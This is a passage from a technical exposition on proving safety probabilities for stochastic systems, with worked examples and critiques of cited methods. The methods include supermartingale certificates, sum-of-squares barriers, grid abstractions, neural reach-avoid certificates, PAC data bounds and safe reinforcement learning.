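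But this rule proves something stronger than the requirement. If there are no answers, V(x) must be at least ε times the average number of requests still to come, so that number must be finite. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a casino where it is infinite. A gambler bets one unit at a time on a fair coin while his wealth is 0 or more. When he is in debt, the casino lends him money, but the coin is biased against him. The requirement is that he is solvent only finitely often.

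This holds with probability 1. A fair coin is certain to take him into debt eventually. If he wins with probability 0.4 while in debt, he gets back from −1 to 0 with probability only 2/3, so he eventually fails to return. But the average time until a fair coin takes him into debt is infinite, so the average number of solvent steps is also infinite, and no finite-valued function V can satisfy the rule. If the gambler's wealth is cut off at a high limit, as in the previous example, the older rule can prove any probability below 1, but not 1 itself.

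Abate and Ichtchenko replace the fixed decrease with a set J of states for each pair, inside I and outside R, with two properties:

- from every state in J, the probability of ever returning to R is at most some number below 1, the same for all of J;
- from every state in I, the process is certain to reach B or J or to leave I.

Then a run that stays in I visits B or J infinitely often. If it visits B infinitely often, it meets the requirement. If it visits J infinitely often, each visit gives it at least some fixed chance of never returning to R, so with probability 1 it eventually stops returning. In the casino, J is the set of all debts.

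An ordinary certificate proves the first property, with R as the unsafe set, J as the guaranteed set and a bound p below 1. The proof of the second uses existing rules for showing that a process is certain to reach a set of states. One of these rules uses a function W ≥ 0 that does not rise on average, and a whole-number function that has some minimum chance of falling at each step. That minimum may depend on how large W is. By Ville's inequality, W probably never gets very large, and while W stays below a given level, the whole-number function is certain to have a long enough run of falls eventually. In the casino, wealth plus 1 serves as both functions while the gambler is solvent, because it is constant on average and falls with probability 1/2.

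The method is provably complete for processes with countably many states. If a requirement holds with probability 1, a certificate of this form exists. If it holds with probability q below 1, a certificate exists for every bound below q. An earlier complete method used functions whose values could be probability distributions, which makes it hard to construct certificates automatically. The new method's functions take only ordinary numbers as values.

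The sets I and J also exist for continuous states, but the result still does not give a complete rule that uses ordinary numbers to prove that a process is certain to reach a given set.

A certificate of this form can't always reach the exact value when the probability is below 1. The gambler who wins with probability 0.51 is again an example. He can reach any fortune on the way to ruin, so I includes all the runs that end in ruin only if it contains every fortune. But then it also includes the runs in which he gets richer forever, which never end in ruin.

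## How is a certificate found when there are too many states to list?

The linear program for h has one unknown per state. Chatterjee and colleagues' tools usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million states. A robot described by only ten quantities, with a hundred possible values each, has 10²⁰ states. If the quantities are continuous, like a position or a temperature, there are infinitely many states, so nobody can write the program down.

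The usual remedy is to stop choosing every value of h separately. We fix a few functions φ₁, …, φ_m in advance and search only among their weighted sums:

h(x) = c₁·φ₁(x) + … + c_m·φ_m(x).

The only unknowns are now the weights and p. The average Ph is the same weighted sum of the functions Pφ₁, …, Pφ_m, so every inequality is still linear in the unknowns. But there is still one inequality for each state, so we need a proof that covers all states at once.

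A certificate from a small family is as valid as any other, but if the family does not contain s, its best bound may be loose, whereas the best bound in the finite case is exact. A poor family may contain no useful certificate.

### Polynomials and sums of squares

For continuous states, a common family is the polynomials up to some degree. We can prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Most of the inequalities have to hold only on part of the state space, such as the safe region. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the standard rule for this case in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*. Suppose the region consists of the points where g(x) ≥ 0. To prove f ≥ 0 there, we only need to find a sum of squares t such that f − t·g is also a sum of squares. Wherever g is non-negative, t·g and f −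 t·g are both non-negative, so their sum, f, is too.

The randomly multiplied number from the previous section gives an example. Its safe region is from −1 to 1, and its certificate was h(x) = (x⁴ + x⁶)/2. The average drop in one step is

h(x) − (Ph)(x) = 0.1188·x⁴ − 0.1105·x⁶,

which is negative for large x. In the safe region, however, 1 − x² ≥ 0, and we can rewrite the drop as

0.0083·x⁴ + 0.1105·x⁴·(1 − x²).

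Both 0.0083·x⁴ and 0.1105·x⁴ are squares, so this one line proves Ph ≤ h at infinitely many states.

A computer can search for such squares using matrices. Let z be the vector of monomials 1, x, x² and so on, up to half the degree of the polynomial. The polynomial is a sum of squares if and only if it equals zᵀQz for some symmetric positive semidefinite matrix Q, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in the entries of Q and the weights of h. The result is a semidefinite program, which is a linear program with the extra condition that certain matrices of unknowns are positive semidefinite. Standard solvers exist for these programs.

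The method requires Ph to be a polynomial as well, so the system's dynamics must be polynomial and we must know enough moments of the noise. It can also miss valid certificates, because some non-negative polynomials in two or more variables are not sums of squares. We accept these limitations in exchange for a condition that a computer can check. Fochesato and colleagues note that it is NP-hard in general even to verify that a given function is a control barrier function, the version of a certificate for systems with a controller.

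Designing the controller at the same time brings back the problem from the section on policies, where the unknown policy multiplies the unknown h. A common approach alternates between fixing the policy to search for h and fixing h to improve the policy. According to Fochesato and colleagues, this approach may not converge, and it needs a workable starting point, which can be hard to find.

One method for linear systems with added noise finds the barrier and the controller together instead of alternating between them. It uses a quadratic barrier, 1 − xᵀΩ⁻¹x, and a controller u = YΩ⁻¹x, where the matrices Ω and Y are unknown. The conditions are then convex in Ω and Y together once one or two other numbers are fixed, and those numbers can be tuned by bisection. If the disturbances are bounded, a solution guarantees safety forever with certainty. A second program handles unbounded disturbances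 and gives a probabilistic guarantee over a fixed number of steps. The method uses only quadratic barriers partly because a higher degree requires higher moments of the noise, which are often hard to estimate from data.

### One example, several families

*Unifying Safety Approaches for Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) compares several methods on one small problem. A number x starts between −0.25 and 0.25, and each step adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1. The safe region is again from −1 to 1, and the horizon is 10 steps. The table shows the probability of staying safe that each method certifies.

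| Method | Certified safety |
|---|---|
| Indicator function of U | 0 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial of degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Polynomial of degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural network with two layers of 32 units | 0.802 |
| Grid with cells 0.1 wide | 0.751 |
| Grid with cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 |
| True probability | 0.9884 |

All rows above the grids use the earlier finite-horizon bound h(x) + βN, where β is the allowed average rise per step. The indicator function of U, which is 1 on the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, is the exact risk when no steps are left, but it gives a poor bound when used as h. This is because β must be at least the average rise at every point in the safe region. At x = 1, half of all disturbances push the process out, so β is 0.5, and ten steps add 5 to the bound. A polynomial that rises gradually towards the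 edge avoids the jump from 0 to 1.

The results for low degrees are worse than they should be. The function h(x) = x², which we used for the same noise in the previous section, is at most 0.0625 at the start and therefore certifies

1 − (0.0625 + 10·0.01) = 0.8375.

This quadratic improves on the reported figures for degrees 2 and 4 and nearly equals the one for degree 8. Every quadratic is also a polynomial of degree at most 4, so the one solver setup behind the degree 2 and degree 4 rows did not find the best polynomial in either family.

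Higher-degree polynomials hardly help, because the formula h(x) + βt limits what any function can certify. As we saw in the previous section, this formula also bounds the risk of a task that ends after t steps on average. Suppose that runs start at 0.25 and an operator immediately cancels ten out of every eleven, chosen at random. The remaining run continues until it leaves the safe region, which takes about 106 steps on average. Over all runs, the average length is less than 10 steps and the risk is 1/11. So h(0.25) + 10β must be at least 1/11 for every valid h, and no function, polynomial or not, can certify a safety probability above about 0.91 with this formula.

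Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that bounds from barrier functions are not, in general, guaranteed to converge to the true probability, because β is a single bound for the entire safe region. Improving on this requires h to depend on the number of steps left.

### Grouping states

A finite abstraction divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a single state. In the running example, we can put states 1 and 2 into one cell and require h to have the same value v on both. The inequalities become

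state 1: 0.7·v ≤ v

state 2: 0.4·v + 0.1 ≤ v, which means v ≥ 1/6.

The best certificate of this form is (1/6, 1/6, 1). It gives the exact bound for A = {1, 2} but a loose one for state 1 alone.

When a cell has only two states, we can check each one. A cell of a continuous system contains infinitely many states, and finding the worst one can be hard. The usual simplification is to record only the range of each transition probability over the cell. Here, the probability of staying in the cell is between 0.4 and 0.7, the probability of moving to the unsafe state is between 0 and 0.1, and the probability of exiting is between 0.3 and 0.5. A chain with such ranges is called an interval Markov chain.

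To get an upper bound on the risk, we take the worst probabilities within these ranges that add up to 1. We can find them without a general solver:

1. Give every destination its lowest probability. This uses up 0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.
2. Give the remaining 0.3 to the most dangerous destinations first. The unsafe state receives its maximum of 0.1, and staying in the cell receives the other 0.2.

The worst case is therefore to fail with probability 0.1, stay with probability 0.6 and exit with probability 0.3. Solving v = 0.6·v + 0.1 gives v = 0.25. This is more than 1/6 because the worst case combines the failure probability of state 2 with the low exit probability of state 1, and no state in the cell has both.

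We get a lower bound on the risk by giving the spare probability to the safest destinations first. That bound is 0 here, so the abstraction bounds the risk between 0 and 0.25. If we split the cell into its two states, every range becomes a single number and both bounds become exact.

In the problem with added noise, Laurenti and Lahijanian repeat this calculation once for each of the ten steps and keep a separate value for every cell and every number of steps left. The limit of 0.91 therefore does not apply. With 20 cells the certified safety is only 0.751, less than our quadratic gives, but with 100 cells it is 0.975. (The caption of their plot has 0.756 for the wider cells.)

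Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bound converges to the true probability as the cells shrink, provided that the safe region is a bounded box and the transition probabilities change at a rate of at most L as the state moves. Their theorem guarantees an error of at most ε over N steps if the cells are no wider than ε/(N·L). In the example, L is about 4, and 100 cells achieved an error of 0.0134. The theorem would require about 6,000 cells to guarantee that error. Laurenti and Lahijanian call this convergence rate conservative and recommend computing the upper and lower bounds instead, since the gap between them limits the actual error.

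The method extends to systems with a choice of actions. For each cell and each number of steps left, we take the action with the lowest worst-case risk. The convergence theorem covers this case, so with fine enough cells the resulting policy comes as close as we like to the safest one. A policy from a barrier search is generally not optimal, for the same reason that the bound is loose. If there is a continuous range of actions, finding the best one for a cell can be hard.

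We can also build the abstraction by computing transition probabilities from one representative point in each cell. This avoids the search for ranges, but the resulting chain is only an approximation, so we have to add an error term to get a valid bound. This error term usually grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the final bound is often looser than the one from ranges.

### Letting h rise for a few steps

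When a search among polynomials fails, the usual response is to raise the degree, which makes the semidefinite program larger. The k-inductive certificates mentioned earlier keep the same degree and loosen the condition instead. Oumer and colleagues use a definition from a 2022 paper, which lets h rise by up to c on average in a single step, as long as its average after k steps is no higher than its present value.

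If h is at most p₀ on A, the risk is then at most

k·p₀ + c·k(k − 1)/2.

The proof splits each run into k interleaved sequences. For k = 3, these contain the states at steps 0, 3, 6, ..., steps 1, 4, 7, ..., and steps 2, 5, 8, .... h is a supermartingale along each sequence, and its average starting values in these three sequences are at most p₀, p₀ + c and p₀ + 2c, respectively. Ville's inequality bounds the risk in each sequence, and adding these bounds gives the formula.

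The factor k can make the bound much looser. In the running example, the function (0.1, 0.2, 1) fails the ordinary inequality at state 1, where the average rises by 0.01 in one step. After three steps the average is about 0.08, below the starting value of 0.1, so the function is 3-inductive and the bound for state 1 is 3·0.1 + 3·0.01 = 0.33. The same function gave a bound of 0.1 earlier, but only by stopping runs in the unsafe state. Stopping does not suit sums of squares, because the average of a polynomial over several steps with stopping is usually not a polynomial.

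In the cases that Oumer and colleagues report, k-inductive certificates alone gained nothing, because the solver never found one. The improvements came from another idea, which they call interpolation-inspired certificates. Here a short chain of functions replaces the single h. With two functions h₀ and h₁, the conditions are

- both functions are non-negative and at least 1 on U;
- h₀ ≤ p₀ on A;
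- Ph₁ ≤ α·h₀ at the safe states, for some chosen α > 0;
- Ph₁ ≤ h₁ at the safe states.

Only h₁ has to be an ordinary supermartingale, and it can be large on A because it is used only after the first step. The function h₀ has to be small on A, but no condition limits its own average one step later. The table shows the results for two models: a predator–prey model with two variables, and a four-variable model of a predator with juvenile and adult stages and its prey.

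| Model | Certificate | Degree | Time in seconds | Certified safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | Ordinary | None found up to 8 | – | – |
| Two variables | k-inductive, k up to 3 | None found up to 6 | – | – |
| Two variables | Chain of two functions | 5 | 14 | 0.856 |
| Four variables | Ordinary | None found up to 8 | – | – |
| Four variables | k-inductive, k up to 3 | None found up to 5 | – | – |
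| Four variables | Chain of three functions | 6 | 207 | 0.9997 |
| Four variables | Chain of two functions with k = 2 | 5 | 1,739 | 0.9997 |

Combining both ideas, as in the last row, lowers the degree from 6 to 5, but the search takes more than eight times as long. This is probably because the model's equations are quadratic, so each step doubles the degree. A polynomial of degree 5 has degree 20 after two steps, while one of degree 6 has degree 12 after one step. In four variables, the matrix Q has 1,001 rows for degree 20, compared with 210 for degree 12.

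We can improve the figure of 0.856 without any new computation. It is 1 − p₀·(1 + α), with p₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.44. The first p₀ term accounts for runs that start unsafe, but there are none because A and U do not overlap. The average of h₁ after one step is at most α·p₀ = 0.044, and by Ville's inequality this also bounds the probability of being unsafe at any step from then on. The same two functions therefore certify 1 − 0.044 = 0.956.

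### An easy system that polynomials handle badly

Oumer and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example that shows how much the family matters. Each step halves x and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.05. The process starts between 2 and 2.3, the unsafe set is the interval from 1.6 to 1.9, and the model covers only values between 0 and 3.

An ordinary certificate of degree 3 proves that the system is safe with probability at least 0.006. Degree 6 raises this bound to 0.108, and degree 10 raises it to 0.389. A chain of two cubics gives 0.141, and the longest combination tested, with four cubics and k = 3, gives 0.495.

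Oumer and colleagues attribute the weak bounds to how close the reachable states are to the unsafe set. But the real danger is negligible, because the process jumps over the unsafe interval. A run that starts at 2.3 moves to about 1.15, and it would take a disturbance of nine standard deviations to land at 1.6 instead. A single low-degree polynomial cannot be at least 1 at every point up to 1.9 and close to 0 both from 2 onwards and near 1.15, but a function that is constant on small cells can.

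The printed cubics also have a flaw that is easy to overlook. The second function in the chain of two is

h₁(x) = 0.633·x³ − 0.849·x² + 0.364·x,

which is negative for x below 0. The semidefinite program requires h₁ ≥ 0 only between 0 and 3, but it computes the average one step later over all values of the noise, including those that lead below 0. Negative values outside the model can thus hide a rise inside it. Under the stated convention, a process that is about to leave the model stays where it is. The average one step after x = 0 is then about 0.006, while h₁(0) = 0, so the supermartingale condition fails. The claimed bound is still true in this example, because the risk is so small, but these functions do not prove it.

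### Neural networks

Sums of squares do not apply directly if the controller is a neural network or the dynamics are not polynomial. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) use neural networks for both h and the policy, and train them together. The policy has to reach a goal E without entering U, with no time limit.

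They call their certificate a reach-avoid supermartingale. They scale it to be at most 1 on A and at least 1/p on U, where p is the allowed risk. Multiplied by p, it satisfies the usual conditions on its values, together with a stricter version of Ph ≤ h:

(Ph)(x) ≤ h(x) − ε at every state outside E where h(x) ≤ 1, for some fixed ε > 0.

The decrease by ε ensures that a run reaches either E or a state where h is at least 1. The average of h starts at p or less and cannot become negative, so it can fall by ε at most p/ε times. The run therefore takes at most p/ε steps on average. By Ville's inequality, it reaches a state where h is at least 1 with probability at most p, so it reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − p.

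The strict decrease rules out processes that are certain to arrive but take infinitely long on average, like the casino in the previous section. It also makes it impossible to prove zero risk when U is not empty, because h would have to be 0 on A and still decrease.

The search is a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier:

1. Train a first version of the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in E and −1 in U.
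2. The learner trains h, and usually the policy too, to satisfy the inequalities on a finite list of states. It estimates Ph by averaging h over randomly sampled next states.
3. The verifier tries to prove the inequalities at all states. If it succeeds, the search is over.
4. If it fails, it adds the states where the check failed to the learner's list and refines its own grid, and the loop returns to step 2.

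Sampling errors during training do not affect the guarantee, because the verifier does not use the samples. It computes a true upper bound on Ph by dividing the noise's range into intervals, bounding the network's output on each, and weighting each bound by its interval's probability.

The verifier can compute this at only finitely many grid points, so it has to account for the states in between. For this it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Suppose every state is within distance τ of a grid point, and let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Between a state and its grid point, the certificate changes by at most L_V·τ, and its average one step later by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. So the average at each grid point has to fall by more than

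τ·L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

With L_V = 2 and the other two constants equal to 1, a grid with τ = 0.01 requires a fall of more than 0.06 at every grid point. The learner also penalizes large Lipschitz constants because flatter networks pass the check on a coarser grid.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with two variables and limited control, a noisy inverted pendulum, and a task of steering around two obstacles. Each attempt could take up to three hours. They compared the method with a simpler approach, which trains a certificate for arrival alone and then checks how large it is on U. The table shows the highest probability of safe arrival that each approach certified. The last column shows a test in which the initial policy received only a fifth of the usual training.

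| Task | Certificate for arrival alone | Joint certificate | Joint certificate, weak first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed |
| Obstacles | Failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

The comparison clearly favours training for safety and arrival together. The exact percentages deserve less weight, because each is a lower bound that a particular training run happened to reach. The linear system, for example, reached a higher figure from the weaker start, so 93.3 percent was not the most that could be proven for it. A failure by itself also tells us little, because the policy may be bad, the learner may have missed a certificate, or the grid may still have been too coarse.

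In the test with weakly trained policies, Žikelić and colleagues also tried to certify each policy without changing it. This failed on all three tasks. Ordinary training with a suitable reward had not produced a policy they could certify. When the learner could adjust the policy along with the certificate, certification succeeded on two of the tasks within three or four rounds of the loop.

### What each extra dimension costs

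All these methods require more computation as the number of state variables grows. A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 100ⁿ cells in n dimensions. A sum-of-squares proof for a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables needs a matrix with one row for each monomial up to degree d, or (n + d)!/(n!·d!) rows.

| State variables | Grid cells, 100 per axis | Rows of Q, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
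| 2 | 10,000 | 15 |
| 4 | 100 million | 70 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 210 |

Laurenti and Lahijanian describe the growth for sums of squares as exponential too. That is right if the degree has to rise with the dimension. For a fixed degree, the number of rows in Q grows only polynomially. For degree 8 it grows roughly as n⁴, so with 20 variables Q would still have more than 10,000 rows. The size also depends on the dynamics, since Ph can have a much higher degree than h.

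A neural network can take many inputs without becoming much larger, but the work of proving that it satisfies the inequalities grows faster with the number of inputs. The verifier of Žikelić and colleagues needs a grid over the whole state space. In four dimensions, a grid ten times finer has 10,000 times as many points. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the computation needed to verify neural barriers grows exponentially with the dimension for other existing methods too.

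Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the effort of the two approaches by the number of optimization problems each solves, and give no running times. A barrier search solves one problem, which may be hard, while an abstraction solves one small problem for each cell at each step. With 100 cells and 10 steps, that is 1,000 problems, but each takes little more than sorting the cells by risk, and a computer can solve those for the same step in parallel. In one dimension, the finer grid is therefore the obvious choice. In six dimensions, a grid of the same fineness would require solving ten trillion problems. Methods that split a system into parts or reduce the number of variables can help, but Laurenti and Lahijanian still regard high-dimensional systems as a central unsolved problem for both approaches.

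## What survives if the transition probabilities are estimated or wrong?

Suppose the chance of moving from state 2 of the running example to the unsafe state 3 is not 0.1 but some number q, and the difference comes out of the exit probability. For the certificate h = (0.12, 0.2, 1), the condition at state 2 becomes

0.4·0.2 + q·1 ≤ 0.2, which means q ≤ 0.12.

The proof therefore holds for any q up to 0.12. The exact solution (2/21, 1/6, 1) stops being a valid certificate if q rises, because Ph = h at states 1 and 2. The looser certificate gives a weaker bound, but the bound holds for more chains.

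The room for error at a state is its slack, h(x) − (Ph)(x), which is 0.02 at state 2 and 0.004 at state 1. The size of the error this covers depends on which transition loses probability. Moving probability from the exit to state 3 raises the average by the full amount moved, because h is 0 at the exit and 1 at state 3. If the probability comes from staying in state 2 instead, the average rises by only 0.8 of the amount moved, so q can reach 0.125.

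At q = 0.12, the true risk from state 2 is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, so here the proof fails exactly when the bound becomes false. In other cases the proof fails while the bound is still true. If the chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 0.43 instead of 0.4, h violates the inequality at state 1, although the true risk from there is only about 0.10.

### Small errors add up

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability we have to move to turn one into the other. Suppose that at every undecided state the true next-state distribution is within ε of the model's, and that h lies between 0 and 1. Moving an amount ε of probability can change the average of h by at most ε, so if Ph ≤ h holds in the model, the true transition probabilities P′ satisfy

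(P′h)(x) ≤ h(x) + ε.

This is the finite-horizon condition with β = ε, so the earlier bounds apply, h(x) + εN for N steps and h(x) + εt for unlimited time. Here t must be the average number of steps before a run of the true chain stops, which may be larger than the model's average.

In the running example, if q rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the error at state 2 is 0.02. A run that starts at state 2 visits it 5/3 times on average. Applied to the exact solution for q = 0.1, the rule therefore gives 1/6 + 0.02·5/3 = 0.2, which is the true risk at q = 0.12.

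Long tasks require very accurate estimates. If a task takes 1,000 steps, an error of 0.001 per step adds 1 to the bound and makes it worthless. Even estimating a single probability near 0.1 with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 90,000 observations.

Without a time limit, even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can change the risk from 0 to 1. The robot that wanders a corridor forever has a risk of 0 in a model where the corridor has no stairs. If it really has a one-in-a-million chance of falling down stairs at each step, it is certain to fall eventually.

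### One certificate for many models

If we know a range for each probability, we can require Ph ≤ h for every model within the ranges. Suppose that from state 2 the chance of failing is between 0.08 and 0.12, of staying between 0.35 and 0.45, and of exiting between 0.45 and 0.55. The procedure from the section on grouping states finds the worst case, which is failing with probability 0.12, staying with probability 0.43 and exiting with probability 0.45. The condition then becomes h(2) ≥ 0.12/0.57, or about 0.211.

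For a fixed h, the average is linear in the transition probabilities, so its largest value occurs at a corner of the set of allowed models. Checking the corners is therefore enough, and the inequalities remain linear in h. This is the certificate for "every policy is safe", with the choice of model treated like the agent's choice of action. It therefore also covers probabilities that change from one step to the next, as long as they stay within their ranges.

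Using a single h for all possible transition probabilities can overstate the risk. Suppose a process tosses the same coin twice and fails if it lands heads and then tails. If the unknown chance of heads is θ, the risk is θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 1/4. But a single h for all θ must be 1 after heads, because the chance of tails could be 1. It must then also be 1 before the first toss, because the chance of heads could be 1. This bound of 1 is exact only if someone can swap the coin between tosses.

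*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) solves this problem by letting the certificate depend on the parameter θ. It adds θ to the state as a quantity that never changes, so the existing theory applies directly. For the coin, h is 1 − θ after heads and θ(1 − θ) at the start. The starting value is at most 1/4 for every θ, which proves the bound.

When the agent can choose its actions, the policy may also depend on the parameter. A proof that a safe policy exists for every parameter value then helps only an agent that knows the value. A robot that can't measure how slippery the floor is needs one policy that is safe for all values.

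Their program searches for polynomial certificates and policies, and divides the parameter space into boxes. In some boxes a policy reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9, and in others every policy misses it with probability at least 0.1. The program splits any box it can't classify. They tested it on a one-dimensional random walk with unknown drift and noise scale. The faster of two constraint solvers classified 87.5 percent of the parameter space in about three minutes, while the other did not reach 70 percent within 15 minutes.

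However, one of their printed examples is wrong. Each step of the walk adds an action between 0 and 0.6, a drift between −0.25 and −0.125, and noise that averages −0.25. Their certificate is supposed to show that under every policy the walk stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1. But if the agent always picks 0.6, the walk rises by at least 0.1 per step on average. The certificate increases with position, so it also rises on average. The walk then passes 90 with probability above 0.99. The program uses certificates of this type to identify boxes in which every policy fails, so those results need a separate check.

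### What data can prove

Often we have only records of what the system did, without exact transition probabilities or reliable ranges for them. Claims about the system's risk then need different kinds of support.

| Claim about state 2 | Support | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In this model, the risk is at most 0.2 | A certificate | The system differs from the model |
| With 98 percent confidence, the risk is at most 0.2 | A certificate and enough random samples | The samples were unlucky or not representative |
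| The estimated risk is 0.167 | A learning algorithm | The estimate can be too low, with no stated limit on the error |

To make a claim with confidence, we only have to show that the average of h after one step is at most h, which doesn't require estimating the whole chain. If n independent samples lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by more than a margin m is at most exp(−2nm²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

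If h = (0.12, 0.2, 1) again and the observed average of h after a step from state 2 is 0.18, the slack is 0.02, and 5,757 recorded steps are enough to conclude with 99 percent confidence that the true average is at most 0.2. At state 1 the slack is only 0.004, but if we know that state 1 never leads straight to state 3, h is at most 0.2 after the step, and the same number of samples is enough. Otherwise we would need about 144,000. Both conclusions hold together with at least 98 percent confidence. No number of samples could confirm the exact solution this way, because it has no slack.

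The calculation is valid only if we choose h before looking at the data. A solver that searches for h using the same data may pick a function that fits sampling noise, and ruling this out takes more samples.

### Safe forever, with unknown noise

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, account for this search. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with a confidence level.) They study systems whose next state is a known continuous function of the present state and a random disturbance. They don't know the disturbance's distribution, but they can sample from it. They also know the exact set of possible disturbances, which is bounded, and assume that every part of it has some chance of occurring.

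Under these assumptions, they prove that a system can stay in a closed, bounded safe region forever with positive probability only if the region contains a robust invariant set. This is a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. If the region contains no such set, then for every starting state some sequence of disturbances drives the system out, and such a sequence eventually occurs. Computing an invariant set requires only the dynamics and the set of possible disturbances, not their probabilities.

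The samples are for the trip to the invariant set. Wu and colleagues look for a function g that is positive only inside the safe region and grows by a factor of at least γ > 1 at each step, for every sampled disturbance. Since g has an upper limit, it can grow only so many times, say K, before the system must have arrived. If g has m adjustable coefficients, they need

(2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples. With confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance then breaks the growth condition with probability at most ε from any given state. The system therefore reaches the invariant set, and stays safe forever, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ.

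For m = 20, ε = 0.001 and δ = one in a million, the formula gives about 67,600 samples. If the trip takes up to 50 steps, the guaranteed probability is 0.951, because the error again counts once per step. Raising the confidence adds comparatively few samples, since even 99 percent confidence would require about 49,200.

All this depends on knowing the dynamics. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) also assumes they are known and leaves unknown dynamics to future work. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) drops this assumption but gives a much weaker guarantee: with confidence 1 − δ, for all but a fraction α₁ of the states, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

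We can't chain this guarantee over many steps, because the system might spend most of its time in the exempt states. The guarantee also requires many samples. With α₁ = α₂ = δ = 0.01 and a family of functions whose VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) is 10, the paper's formula gives about 6.7 million samples for a claim about one step.

### Learning the risk by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can estimate the safety function without any model. Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate S(x) for each undecided state and corrects it after every step. When the system moves from x to y, the update is

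S(x) ← S(x) + α·(c + S(y) − S(x)),

where c is 1 if y is unsafe and 0 otherwise, S is 0 on U and E, and α is a small learning rate. With S(2) = 0.2 and α = 0.1, a move from state 2 to state 3 raises S(2) to 0.28, an exit lowers it to 0.18, and staying leaves it unchanged. On average it falls by 0.002, a tenth of the way from 0.2 to the value 0.18 that one step of value iteration would give.

To learn the risk of a dangerous policy this way, we would have to run it. *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2023) avoids this by using a proxy set, which is a set of states that every run must pass through before it can enter U. In the running example, {2} is a proxy set. The risk from any state is at most the largest risk in the proxy set, so the agent can follow the dangerous policy outside the proxy set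 if it switches to a known safe policy inside it.

The data then come from the safe policy rather than the dangerous one being evaluated, and the method corrects for this with importance sampling. If the dangerous policy takes an action with probability 0.5 and the safe one takes it with probability 0.04, each occurrence of that action gets a weight of 0.5/0.04 = 12.5. The method requires the proxy set and a safe policy on it in advance. The estimates converge to the true risks as the number of steps grows, but there is no error bound for any finite number of steps.

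Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on a 12-state process, using ten million episodes. For the dangerous policy, every estimate was within 0.007 of the true risk, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.79. For the safer policy that generated the data, seven of the eight estimates were too low. The worst was 0.0155, about half the true risk of 0.0314, so it would fail as an upper bound.

In the title, "without safety violation" means only that the risk in each episode stays below a limit, here 0.1. Averaged over the starting states, the true risk during learning was about 0.064. At that rate, ten million episodes would include about 640,000 failures, which would be harmless in a simulation but not on a road.

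### Improving a policy while staying within the bound

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) adds a confidence statement. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from observed transitions and, before each episode, solves the linear program for visit counts from the section on policies. To be safe despite estimation errors, it adds three times an error margin to the estimated risk of each visit to a state-action pair. The margin shrinks as the agent gathers data. One of the three margins covers error in the chance of stepping straight into U, and the other two cover errors in where else the process goes. The proof adds up these errors along the run, as in the rule for total variation above.

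At first the surcharges are so large that the program has no solution, so the agent uses a baseline policy. At each step, this policy takes a known safe action, which never leads straight to U, with probability at least 1 − p/T, where T is an upper limit on the length of a run. The risk per step is at most p/T, so the total risk over a run is at most p. For a chosen w, the probability is at least 1 − 2w that every policy the agent uses in a planned number of episodes has a risk of at most p.

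The limit T must hold with certainty under every policy, which is a stronger assumption than requiring every run to end. The running example does not satisfy it, since a run can stay in state 2 for any number of steps.

In a simulation with five states, p = 0.5 and w = 0.01, the risk stayed below 0.5 in every episode and the reward approached the optimum.

But the margins are wide. With 10,000 planned episodes of this example, their formula still adds a margin of about 0.31 per visit at the end, even for a risky action that the agent has tried in every episode.

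In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) use slack for another purpose, to let the agent change its policy. They start from a safe policy with risk s(x) and average duration t(x), and form the certificate h = s + ε·t, with ε as large as the bound allows. They call h a Lyapunov function, after a similar tool for proving stability. Any new policy that satisfies Ph ≤ h is also safe.

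In the running example with the careful and quick actions, a start in state 2 and a bound of 0.2, ε is (0.2 − 1/6)/(5/3) = 0.02 and h(2) is 0.2. If the agent is quick with probability w, the condition is

(1 − w)·0.18 + w·0.3 ≤ 0.2,

so w can be at most 1/6. This is the same policy that the linear program found.

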